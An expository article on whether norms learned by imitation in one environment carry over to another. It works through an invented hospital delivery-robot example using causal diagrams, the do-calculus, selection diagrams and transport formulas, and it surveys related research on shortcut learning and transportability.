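# When Norms Learned from Behavior in One Environment Hold in Another

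## Norms, demonstrations and causal models: the background

Imitation learning trains a machine on recordings of people, or of other machines, doing a task. The recordings are called demonstrations, and whoever acts in them is the demonstrator. The goal is usually a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Demonstrations also contain information about norms, meaning what people avoid, require or take care over. Designers would like machines to learn these norms from behavior because people have rarely written them down. They then use the machine in a target environment that differs from the source environment, where the demonstrator worked, and a norm that held in the source may fail in the target.

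Much of the theory for judging whether a finding carries over to a new setting comes from causal inference, the study of what happens when someone intervenes in a system. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that researchers who apply findings from one population to another mostly list "threats", or things that might go wrong, and seldom state the assumptions that would justify doing so. They were writing about experiments on human populations, but the same problem arises when a norm learned from behavior in one environment is applied in another.

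### A delivery robot and two hospitals

Consider an invented case, with invented numbers. A delivery robot learns from records of porters in Hospital A, who push trolleys along the corridors and slow down near patients. It will then work in Hospital B. Each record covers one pass along a stretch of corridor and has five variables:

- N, whether a patient is nearby;
- M, whether the floor has a yellow marking;
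- F, whether the nearest patient is frail;
- X, whether the porter slows down;
- Y, whether a near-collision follows, meaning that the trolley is still moving when it comes within half a meter of the patient.

Porters judge a patient's frailty at a glance. The robot's sensors detect patients and floor paint but not frailty, and the records include frailty only because a nurse walked along and noted it. In Hospital A, planners painted yellow along the routes that patients walk, so paint and patients nearly always appear together. In Hospital B, yellow paint marks the loading bays, where no patient goes.

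### Habit, constraint and reason

Social scientists use "norm" more strictly than engineers do. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community both follow and demand that others follow. Standing in line for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it. The porters' records show what people do but almost never show them demanding it of one another, so a learner with only those records cannot tell a hospital rule from a shared convenience. For such a learner, a norm can only be a regularity in what people do, avoid or require. Norms are also closely tied to places. When Malle and colleagues asked people, in their initial research, which prescriptions applied in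 everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene.

Even when it only describes a regularity in behavior, "slow down near patients" can mean several things. One is a habit, which is the probability that a porter slows given what the porter perceives. In Hospital A, porters slow beside 90% of frail patients and 30% of the others. For the habit to hold in Hospital B, people there must choose their actions in the same way, and the robot must perceive whatever the porters were reacting to.

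A norm can also be a constraint, meaning a state or an action that porters try to avoid. Here that state is a trolley moving within half a meter of a patient. The near-collisions show that porters do not always succeed. A constraint carries over to Hospital B if the same states should be avoided there, even if avoiding them takes different actions.

Finally, the norm can be a reason, as when porters slow down because doing so prevents near-collisions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise by defining intention. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, since she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Similarly, a porter who knew that a trolley at full speed would certainly miss the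 patient would presumably not slow down. Slow trolleys also rattle less, but the porter would still slow down if the trolley were certain to be silent at full speed, so the quiet is a side effect. When an agent acts for several reasons at once, guaranteeing just one outcome may not change its choice, so Ward and colleagues extend the definition to sets of outcomes.

Their definition depends on what the agent believes, but porters can be wrong about what slowing achieves, so it is the actual effect of slowing on near-collisions that has to carry over. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a related test for agency. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By that standard, a porter has a reason for slowing if they would stop once it no longer helped; otherwise, they have only a habit.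 Records from a single hospital cannot distinguish a reason from a habit, because slowing works the same way there every day.

The distinction matters because the habit and the reason for it can each carry over to a new hospital without the other. Suppose porters in Hospital B slow down exactly as often as those in Hospital A, but patients there take a slow trolley as an invitation to cross in front of it. The habit has carried over, but slowing now causes near-collisions. Or suppose Hospital B is short of porters, who hurry past nine patients in ten. The habit is then lost, although slowing would protect patients as well as it does in Hospital A.

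The constraint can still hold where copying the habit would be dangerous. A porter in Hospital A walks at 1.5 meters per second, starts braking two meters from the patient, decelerates at 1.5 meters per second squared and stops after 0.75 meters. On Hospital B's polished floors, the loaded robot can decelerate at only 0.5 meters per second squared, so at the same speed it needs 2.25 meters to stop. If it brakes where the porter did, it hits the patient. To stay half a meter away, it has to start braking at 2.75 meters.

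### Structural causal models and their diagrams

Judging which of these readings survives a move requires an account of what produces what. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and unobserved factors, together with a probability distribution over those factors. Pearl and Bareinboim treat every equation as a mechanism that stays as it is unless someone intervenes on it. For Hospital A the equations have this form:

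- N = f_N(L, U_N)
- M = f_M(L, U_M)
- F = f_F(U_F)
- X = f_X(N, F, U_X)
- Y = f_Y(N, F, X, U_Y)

L is the layout of the ward. It is missing from the records, and it determines both where patients walk and where the planners painted. Each U stands for everything else that affects one variable, so U_X includes the porter's mood, for example. L and the U terms are assumed to be independent of one another. The porter's decision has its own equation in the model, alongside the others. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) insist on this treatment: for a learner watching a physician prescribe, the physician's choices are part of the environment, just as the patient's biology is.

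The causal diagram shows the structure of the equations without their details. It has a node for each recorded variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a two-headed arrow between variables that share an unobserved cause. The hospital diagram has the arrows N → X, F → X, N → Y, F → Y and X → Y, and a two-headed arrow between N and M. An arrow means only that one variable may directly affect another, so the substantive claims are in the missing arrows. Omitting M → X assumes that porters pay no attention to the paint, and omitting M → Y assumes that paint by itself neither causes nor prevents a near-collision.

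*A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a diagram of this kind for a real robot, learned in simulated conference-like settings, in which crowding and obstacles force the robot to slow down. To move from simulation to a real building, the developers keep the arrows and re-estimate only the numbers attached to them. This requires much less data, but it depends on the arrows being the same in both places. The developers say this assumption could fail if people deliberately obstruct the robot or if the model omits a physical factor such as battery temperature.

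### Observing an action and setting it

Of 10,000 recorded passes in Hospital A, 2,000 went by a patient, and half of those patients were frail. Porters never slowed when nobody was nearby. The 2,000 passes by a patient divide as follows.

| Nearest patient | Porter slowed | Passes | Near-collisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | Yes | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Frail | No | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Not frail | Yes | 300 | 3 | 1% |
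| Not frail | No | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| All | Yes | 1,200 | 93 | 7.75% |
| All | No | 800 | 51 | 6.4% |

Slowing cuts the risk of a near-collision to a third of its level, both for frail patients and for the rest. It looks harmful in the combined rows because porters slow mostly for frail patients, who have more near-collisions whatever the porter does. Statisticians call this confounding, in which a common cause of the action and the outcome creates an association between them in addition to any effect the action has.

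The notation do(x) distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. P(Y | X = 1) is the probability of a near-collision in passes where the porter happened to slow. P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the probability if something made every trolley slow. To compute it, we replace the equation for X with X = 1 and leave every other equation unchanged. Beside patients in Hospital A, half of them frail, always slowing would give a rate of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, and never slowing would give 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 3% = 16.5%. These are the relevant rates for the robot because it will set its own speed.

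Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker example, in which a clinic offers two treatments. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, who recover under neither treatment, and treatment 1 to everyone else. If treatment 1 lowers the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, one of the values the example allows, the recorded recovery rates are 25% under treatment 1 and zero under treatment 0. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, compared with 20% for treatment 1.

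### Reading independence off a diagram

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other. A causal diagram implies a list of such independences, and a criterion known as d-separation extracts them. It works on paths, meaning chains of arrows between two variables regardless of which way the arrows point. A set of variables blocks a path in either of two cases:

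- the path passes through a member of the set that has an arrow leading out of it along the path;
- the path contains a collider, a variable at which two arrowheads meet, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set.

If a set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given that set in every distribution the diagram permits.

Every path from the marking M to slowing X goes through N, and on each path at least one arrow points out of N. Knowing N therefore blocks every path, so the diagram implies that once we know whether a patient is nearby, knowing whether the floor is marked doesn't help predict whether the porter slows. We can test this against the records. Porters passed a patient 2,000 times, 1,900 on marked floor and 100 on unmarked floor, and slowed on 60% of the passes in each group. If they had been following the paint, the percentages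 would differ.

Conditioning on a collider, by contrast, creates an association. On the path M ↔ N → X ← F, slowing is a collider. Across all passes in Hospital A, the nearest patient is frail half the time on both marked and unmarked floor, so paint and frailty are not associated. They become associated if we look only at the passes where the porter did not slow. On marked floor a patient was always present, and a porter who kept up speed had usually seen that the patient was sturdy, so only 12.5% of the nearest patients are frail. On unmarked floor there was mostly no patient to slow for, so the share stays at about 50%. An analyst who received only these records would find that yellow paint predicts a sturdy patient.

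### What the records can settle

Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal quantity identifiable, given some assumptions and some kind of data, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of data also give the quantity the same value. If a quantity is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind cannot make it so.

With the nurse's column, the effect of slowing is identifiable. Among passes by a patient, slowing and near-collisions are connected by the effect itself and by the path X ← F → Y, and holding frailty fixed blocks that path. Hence

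P(Y | do(x), N = 1) = Σ_f P(Y | x, f, N = 1) P(f | N = 1),

which is the average that gave 5.5% and 16.5%.

Without the column, the effect is not identifiable. In a rival model, frailty plays no part, porters slow at random beside 60% of patients, and slowing itself raises the rate of near-collisions from 6.4% to 7.75%, perhaps because it startles people. This model generates exactly the same records of patients, paint, slowing and near-collisions as the true model. A designer who trusted the rival model would tell the robot never to slow down.

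### Many decisions in a row

A delivery takes hundreds of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The standard model of such a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, dynamics and a reward. The dynamics give the probability of each next state based only on the present state and action. The reward is a number for each step. A policy assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards given less weight.

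For the robot, a state includes its position, speed, load and distance to the nearest patient. The actions are to accelerate, hold speed or brake. The dynamics cover braking distance and how patients move, and the reward might be 10 points for a delivery, minus 100 for a near-collision and minus 1 for each minute of travel. The porters' records contain states and actions but no rewards. In these terms, a habit is a feature of the demonstrator's policy, a constraint is a set of states or actions that the policy avoids, and a reason depends on both the dynamics and the reward.

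Confounding persists in this setting. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop whose manager decides each day whether to reorder, subject to errors that also affect the profit. In the records, days with an empty shelf and no order have an expected profit of 0.1. If an automated system replaces the manager and takes the same action in the same state, the expected profit is 0.82, because the system's choice carries no information about the manager's error. Tabulating dynamics and rewards from the manager's records therefore produces a well-formed Markov decision process that is wrong for the automated system.

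### Why held-out accuracy says little about the target

Developers usually judge a learned policy by how well it predicts the actions in demonstrations held out from training. Suppose one version of the robot has learned to slow whenever a patient is nearby, and another to slow on yellow paint. Over 10,000 held-out passes from Hospital A, the patient rule matches the porters' actions 92.0% of the time and the paint rule 91.8%. The difference is 20 passes, all on the few unmarked stretches where a patient was present.

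Hospital B has the same traffic and its porters have the same habits, but the paint rule does not slow beside any of the 2,000 patients there. If 1,000 of the other passes cross loading bays, the rule still agrees with the porters 78% of the time, because most passes have nobody to slow for. Even an agreement score measured in the target environment can therefore look tolerable when the rule does not follow the norm.

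Real robots make the same mistake. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a robot policy on two sets of demonstrations, each pairing one camera viewpoint with one instruction. When they gave one instruction from the other's viewpoint, the robot tended to do the task that went with the viewpoint, and it succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75%. Variety helped only when it broke the pairing; in a simulated version, success on new pairings fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten but each task had its own viewpoint. *CUPID* (2025) reports a robot that relied on a white background and pulled a book straight off the shelf even when another book lay on top. It succeeded 44% of the time, and 84% after its developers rebalanced the demonstrations.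 *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that removing six irrelevant cubes sharply reduced a robot's performance.

An older example from medicine uses data from real hospitals, though it concerns diagnoses rather than norms. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one training hospital and 1.2% from the other, so ranking images by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network could also tell the two hospitals' images apart almost without error. When Zech and colleagues built training sets that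 differed only in how unevenly the disease was spread between the two hospitals, a tenfold imbalance improved the score on new images from those hospitals but produced no similar gain at the third. External performance was significantly worse than internal performance in three of the study's five comparisons.

Models can lose accuracy even between similar institutions. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* (2026) covers seven hospitals in one Chinese province that share a protocol and laboratory workflow. The main accuracy score was already low in internal validation, and it was 30.9% lower on a hospital left out of training.

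Policies that act have a further difficulty, which would arise even if the two hospitals were identical. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that each action affects the next state, so a small error can take the robot into situations that no demonstration contains. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested four kinds of policy on a robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, comparing their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real attempts. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts the arm never left its resting position, a failure that could not appear in the held-out demonstrations because the demonstrator always moved.

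Part of that reversal is an artifact of Cowling scoring the policies over different numbers of future steps. The only pair he scored over the same number gives a more informative comparison. Their held-out errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among attempts in which the arm started, the pair's success rates were almost the same, and held-out error predicted success well for the weaker policy. These results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, under dimmer light than in the demonstrations, so they do not give a general failure rate. They do suggest that held-out error is useful in situations that the demonstrations cover.

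### The order of work

Deciding whether the robot can rely on the porters' norm in Hospital B takes more than a better score in Hospital A. The first step is to name the quantity that has to carry over, which may be a probability of slowing, a set of states to avoid or an effect under do(x). The second is to mark each mechanism that may differ between the hospitals with a selection node on the diagram. Some of the diagram's assumptions have consequences that data can check, such as the independence of paint and slowing given a patient, and these need testing before anyone relies on the assumptions. Others, including the assumption that people in Hospital B want the same care taken at all, may be impossible to test with any records from Hospital A.

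Whatever passes the tests is used to recover the norm in a form that still holds after the change, for instance as a constraint that still makes sense with a longer braking distance. If the records don't identify the quantity, as happens when the nurse's column is missing, the remaining option is to bound it by working out the range of values the records allow, and then to check whether the robot would be acceptable at the worst of them.

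## Drawing a selection diagram and deriving a transport formula

A porter slows down because of the effect this has on near-collisions. Pearl and Bareinboim use "transportability" to mean that such an effect can be worked out in a new population with the help of findings from another. In their method, the analyst draws a diagram showing where the two environments may differ, then uses it to look for a formula that gives the effect in the target environment from data that can be collected. An asterisk marks the target, so P(y | do(x)) is the effect in Hospital A and P*(y | do(x)) is the effect in Hospital B.

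### Marking where the hospitals may differ

To draw a selection diagram, the analyst starts with a causal diagram that fits both environments. If a variable's equation, or the distribution of its unobserved factors, might differ between the environments, the analyst adds a selection node S with an arrow into that variable. Switching from source to target then means conditioning on the value s* of the selection nodes, so P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*).

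Leaving a selection node off a variable is a strong assumption, because it means that the variable's mechanism is the same in both environments. Adding a node means only that the mechanism might differ. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, give this warning about missing selection nodes and missing arrows. A very cautious analyst could put a node on every variable, but the source data would then support no conclusion about the target.

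In the invented hospital example, four of the five variables need a node:

- F, because Hospital B has fewer frail patients;
- M, because its yellow paint marks loading bays;
- N, because its patients may walk along different corridors;
- X, because its porters may be in more of a hurry.

Near-collisions, Y, get no selection node, which means that a trolley passing an equally frail patient at the same speed carries the same risk in both hospitals. That would be false on Hospital B's polished floors, where trolleys take longer to stop, so we assume for now that Hospital B has covered them with the flooring used in Hospital A.

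The method also requires one diagram to fit both places. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists what the standard theory assumes: the same variables, the same arrows, and a known set of mechanisms that may differ. If porters in Hospital B slowed for yellow paint, its diagram would have an arrow M → X that Hospital A's lacks. Pearl and Bareinboim can handle some such cases by starting from the target's diagram, but they do not cover cases where cause and effect are reversed.

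Extensions of the method also depend on omitted nodes. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) covers cases where treating one person also affects that person's contacts. It allows the two networks to differ in who the people are and how they are connected, and assumes that everything else works the same way in both.

### When an effect carries over

An effect is transportable if observational and experimental data from the source, together with observational data from the target, determine it uniquely in every pair of models that fits the selection diagram.

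The simplest case is direct transportability, where the effect is the same in both environments and needs no adjustment. This holds if X blocks every path from the selection nodes to Y that remains after all arrows into X are deleted. If the hospitals differed only in how readily porters slow down, the only selection node would point at X, and deleting the arrows into X would remove its path to Y. The reason for slowing down would then hold in both hospitals, even if porters in one had lost the habit. Polished floors put a selection node on Y instead, so the reason may no longer hold even if porters slow down as readily as before.

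An effect is trivially transportable if records from the target alone identify it. If a nurse in Hospital B recorded frailty, and porters there sometimes slowed and sometimes did not for both frail and non-frail patients, Hospital B's records would identify the effect of slowing, whatever its floors were like. Designers who learn a norm in one place to use it in another seldom have such records.

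Most useful cases lie between these two and depend on an S-admissible set. A set of variables is S-admissible if, once the arrows into X are removed, the outcome is independent of the selection nodes given X and the set. In the hospital diagram, patient presence and frailty form such a set. Frailty blocks the path S → F → Y. Presence blocks S → N → Y and S → M ↔ N → Y, the path that runs through the paint. If a selection node pointed directly to Y, no set of variables could block that arrow.

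### Deriving the reweighting formula

The derivation uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). As Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, sets them out, each rule applies when an independence holds in a version of the diagram with some arrows deleted. In an expression for the distribution of Y under do(x):

1. We may add or drop an observation z if Y is independent of Z, given X and the other conditioning variables, once the arrows into X are gone.
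2. We may exchange the action do(z) for the observation z if the same independence holds once the arrows into X and out of Z are gone.
3. We may add or drop an action do(z) if it holds once the arrows into X and into Z are gone, except that arrows stay on any member of Z that is an ancestor of a conditioning variable.

Let Z now be an S-admissible set that the action does not affect, such as age or frailty. Averaging over Z in the target gives

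P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*).

Because Z is S-admissible, rule 1 removes s* from the first factor:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*).

Slowing a trolley does not make anyone frail, so rule 3 removes do(x) from the second factor. What remains is P(z | s*), which is the distribution of Z in the target:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The first factor comes from an experiment in the source and the second from a count in the target. Such an expression is called a transport formula. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying results from a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older. The formula weights the effect in each Los Angeles age group by New York's age distribution. Demographers have reweighted this way for over a century, and the diagram adds a condition for when this is valid. The formula can fail if Z is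 only a proxy for age, such as language skill, even when the recorded data look the same as they would if Z were age.

### The porters' reason in Hospital B

Suppose Hospital A has bought new trolleys since the nurse made her notes, so the earlier near-collision rates no longer apply. It runs an experiment in which, each time the porter passes a patient, a coin toss decides whether the porter slows down. The table gives invented results for each kind of patient, then the averages for each hospital. Half the patients in Hospital A are frail, compared with a tenth in Hospital B.

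| Patients | Near-collisions at normal speed | Near-collisions at slow speed | Points of risk prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| Sturdy | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| Hospital A, half frail | 6% | 1% | 5 |
| Hospital B, a tenth frail | 2.8% | 1% | 1.8 |

The figure for Hospital B at normal speed is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. The formula gives this figure without an experiment at Hospital B. The only data it needs from there is the share of frail patients, which a nurse could count in an afternoon.

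Slowing also delays deliveries. If the delay is justified only when slowing prevents more than 3 points of risk, the porters' reason holds in Hospital A and fails in Hospital B. Slowing prevents exactly 3 points when the frail share is 25% (0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3), so the count in Hospital B only has to be precise enough to tell whether the share is above 25%. The 3-point threshold is a judgment about how much delay matters, and the calculation assumes that both hospitals would make the same judgment.

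For a frail patient, slowing reduces risk by 9 points in either hospital. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, state the general result that if only the mix of situations changes, the best action in each situation stays the same, provided the policy can tell the situations apart. A robot that could recognize frailty should slow for frail patients and keep its speed near sturdy ones in both hospitals. This robot's sensors cannot detect frailty, so it needs to use the same rule for all patients, and the best such rule depends on the mix of frail and sturdy patients.

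### A difference between the action and the outcome

The reweighting formula fails if the action changes Z. Suppose the two hospitals have the same mix of patients, but patients in Hospital B treat a slow trolley as a signal to cross. Let Z now record whether the patient steps into the trolley's path. Z is then on the causal path from slowing to near-collisions, and the selection node points to it.

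Averaging over Z gives the same two factors as before. Rule 1 again removes s* from the first, because Z still blocks the path from S to Y. In the second factor, P(z | do(x), s*), the action has to stay, because speed affects whether patients step out. If nothing influences both the porter's speed and the patient's stepping out, rule 2 exchanges do(x) for x, and the formula becomes

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

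To get the new weights, someone in Hospital B has to watch how often patients step in front of slow trolleys and fast ones.

In Hospital A, say, 10% of patients step out whatever the trolley's speed. Near-collisions happen only when a patient steps out, 60% of the time at normal speed and 10% of the time at slow speed. These figures match Hospital A's overall rates of 6% and 1%. In Hospital B, 10% of patients step out in front of a trolley at normal speed and 70% in front of a slow one. The formula gives 0.1 × 60% = 6% at normal speed and 0.7 × 10% = 7% at slow speed, so slowing down in Hospital B raises the risk by 1 percentage point. If we had carried Hospital A's effect over unchanged, we would have predicted a reduction of 5 points.

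The result assumes that frailty affects the porter's speed and the risk of a near-collision but not whether the patient steps out. If a hidden factor such as crowding affected both speed and stepping out, observation alone would no longer be enough. Hospital B could still run a small experiment that varied trolley speed and recorded only whether patients stepped out, which happens far more often than a near-collision.

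Pearl and Bareinboim had a medical use in mind for the formula. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers sell drugs that lower cholesterol, and the relation between treatment and cholesterol changes in the population. The formula would then give the treatment's new effect on heart disease without another long trial. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, knew of no published study that convincingly justified adjusting in this way for a variable the treatment affects. The formula is mathematically sound, but its conditions may be hard to defend in practice.

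### What completeness means

In both derivations, each term in the final formula either lacks s* and describes the source, where experiments are possible, or lacks do(x) and describes something an observer can record in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim generalize this: an effect is transportable if the rules of the do-calculus can reduce P(y | do(x), s) to an expression in which S appears only in terms without a do-operator.

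In larger diagrams the reduction may take several rounds, because the effect of the action on an intermediate variable can itself need transporting. One of their examples ends with

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t).

The two terms with do(x) come from experiments in the source, and P*(z | w) and P*(t) come from records in the target. Two other variables in the diagram do not appear in the formula, so nobody has to measure them. An analyst can learn this from the diagram before collecting any data.

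*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves that the do-calculus is complete for causal effects of this form. If its rules, together with ordinary probability, yield no transport formula, then none exists. The paper also gives an algorithm that settles every case, so the answer doesn't depend on an analyst's skill at finding derivations. The algorithm splits the effect into smaller factors and tries to transport each one directly from the source. If that fails, it tries to identify the factor from the target's records. When both fail, the diagram contains a particular pattern of hidden common causes and selection nodes, which the algorithm returns as proof that no formula exists.

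Completeness covers only what follows from the diagram, with no restriction on the equations. Further assumptions, such as that two causes add up without interacting, can make more effects transportable. Completeness also doesn't prevent errors that come from a wrong diagram. If an analyst forgets the polished floors and leaves out the node on Y, the algorithm will return a formula that gives the wrong answer.

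### A diagram with no transport formula

Suppose Hospital B keeps its polished floors and nobody in either hospital records frailty. Slowing still affects near-collisions, a hidden common cause links the two, and a selection node points at Y. Bareinboim and Pearl call this diagram the s-bow arc and show that it is the smallest in which transport is impossible.

The proof constructs two models that produce the same available data but different effects in the target. All variables take the value 0 or 1. The hidden cause U is a fair coin, and in both models the demonstrator sets X equal to U. Let D be 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match. In the source, both models have Y = D. In the target, the first model has Y = 1 − D, while the second has Y = 1 whatever D is.

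| Data | Y = 1 in the first model | Y = 1 in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the source | 0% | 0% |
| Experiment in the source | 50% | 50% |
| Records from the target | 100% | 100% |
| Experiment in the target | 50% | 100% |

The demonstrator always matches X to U, so D is always 0 in the records and the two models predict the same data. When someone else sets X, it differs from U half the time. The models then predict the same result in the source but different results in the target. Only an experiment in the target could distinguish them, and the available data do not include one.

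A selection node can cause this trouble even if it doesn't point at the outcome. If slowing affects whether patients step out, a hidden factor affects both, and the hospitals differ in how patients respond, the effect of slowing on near-collisions is again not transportable. Data may still limit the effect to a range. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows this for decisions that draw on data from other environments.

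### Demonstrations are not experiments

The standard theory assumes that someone has run experiments in the source, and the frailty calculation relied on one. But demonstrations are observational, since porters choose when to slow. The learner therefore has to identify the effect in the source, P(y | do(x), z), from the porters' records before transporting it.

Suppose Hospital A had skipped the coin tosses and only had records of porters pushing the new trolleys past patients 2,000 times. Porters still slow for 90% of frail patients and 30% of sturdy ones. They have 12 near-collisions on the 1,200 passes where they slow, a rate of 1%, and 24 on the other 800, a rate of 3%. Frailty confounds this comparison, as it did with the old trolleys, so slowing appears to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points when it actually reduces it by 5. A designer using the 3-point threshold would conclude that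 the reason for slowing fails even in Hospital A.

If the records include frailty, holding it fixed again removes the bias. The 100 fast passes by frail patients produced 10 near-collisions and the 900 slow ones produced 9, which gives the experimental rates of 10% and 1%. The sturdy patients' rates also match. Within each group, rule 2 allows the observation x to replace do(x), and the transport formula for passes by a patient becomes

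P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_f P(y | x, f) P*(f).

Conditioning on frailty does two separate jobs here. It blocks the path X ← F → Y, which distorts the comparison within Hospital A, and it blocks S → F → Y, through which the hospitals differ. Huitfeldt and colleagues, who use one set of variables for both jobs, say that they do so only to keep the notation simple. The jobs can easily call for different variables:

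- Porters may also slow on wet floors, where near-collisions are more common, without anyone recording the wet. Frailty then accounts for the difference between the hospitals, but the estimate from Hospital A is still biased.
- Hospital B's corridors may be darker, which makes near-collisions more likely, although porters pay no attention to the light. The estimate from Hospital A is then correct for Hospital A and may be wrong for Hospital B.

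Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, call these problems failures of internal and external validity. An unbiased estimate for the target needs both kinds of validity. When an estimate from observational data disagrees with a later trial in the target, the disagreement alone does not show which kind failed. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) points out that a study can be right about its own population and still not match the trial, because unrecorded factors that alter the effect are distributed differently in the two populations.

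The formula also requires overlap, which *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) lists separately from the validity of the source study. Overlap means that every kind of person in the target must have had some chance of being in the source. If Hospital B has a children's ward and Hospital A has none, the formula has no rate to use for children. Observational records must also include both actions for each kind of patient. This is a problem for learning norms, because the most conscientious demonstrators provide the least evidence of what their care achieves. If porters slowed for all frail patients, there would be no record of what happens to them at normal speed. Even in the example, the 10% rate is based on only 100 passes.

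### Choosing what to condition on

Huitfeldt and colleagues doubt that analysts can often find an S-admissible set. The set has to account for every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the two populations, and they consider this implausible unless the investigators fully understand how the people in the study were sampled. They often prefer to assume that a particular measure of the effect, such as the ratio of two risks, is the same in both populations among people with the same relevant characteristics. Their example is a trial that finds no effect of homeopathy on heart disease. If the distribution of unmeasured causes of heart disease differs in another population, no S-admissible set is available and the method cannot be used to draw a conclusion about that population, although the null result may well hold there too.

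This objection is weaker when the decision depends only on a difference in risk. Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up trial of a program to prevent cognitive decline. Risk depends on blood pressure and on a gene, but the number of points by which the program lowers risk depends only on blood pressure. Blood pressure alone is then enough to transport the difference in risk, though not the risk in each group. Likewise, if the darker corridors in Hospital B added one point of risk at either speed, slowing would still lower risk by 1.8 points. To use this shortcut, the analyst must know something about the form of the outcome's equation, which the selection diagram does not provide.

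Mehrotra and colleagues also simulated what happens when analysts include variables they don't need. Every S-admissible set they tried gave unbiased estimates. The most accurate set included all causes of the outcome, even those that did not differ between populations. The least accurate set added a variable that differed between the populations but had no influence on the outcome. They therefore advise analysts to look for causes of the outcome first, even though differences between populations are easier to spot.

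Yellow paint is the kind of variable they warn about. It is the most visible difference between the hospitals, but it has no effect on near-collisions. All the patients in Hospital B walk on unmarked floor, while only 100 of the 2,000 recorded passes by patients in Hospital A were on unmarked floor. Conditioning on paint would therefore discard 95% of the relevant evidence without correcting for anything.

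### Combining several sources

Sometimes no single source is enough. Suppose Hospital B has not opened yet, so nobody can count its frail patients. Hospital C serves the same district and has the same mix of patients, a tenth of them frail, but its floors are still polished. Slowing there prevents 22 points of risk for frail patients and 2 for sturdy ones, or 4 on average. Hospital A has the same kind of floors as B but a different mix of patients. Combining A's rates for each kind of patient with C's share of frail patients gives the correct answer for B, 1.8 points.

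Averaging the two source hospitals' overall effects gives 4.5 points, well above the threshold of 3. Slowing is worthwhile at both of them, but not at Hospital B. Pearl criticizes conventional meta-analysis, which pools studies by taking weighted averages, for "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, work through a case where a treatment X affects a biomarker Z, and Z affects survival Y. The first source, a, shares with the target only the way the treatment changes the biomarker. The second, b, shares only the way the biomarker changes survival. Neither source alone gives the effect in the target, but together they do:

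P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P^a(z | do(x)) P^b(y | do(z)).

Bareinboim and Pearl (2014), in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, extend transportability results to sources that allow experiments on only some variables. They prove that the do-calculus is complete for this problem as well.

*General Transportability* (Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) gives the most useful version for learning from demonstrations, because it accepts any mixture of observational and experimental data from any number of places. An analyst could combine porters' records from three hospitals with one small experiment in a fourth. The algorithm returns a formula whenever one exists. If it returns none, the analyst can't compute the effect from those data sets without further assumptions about the equations.

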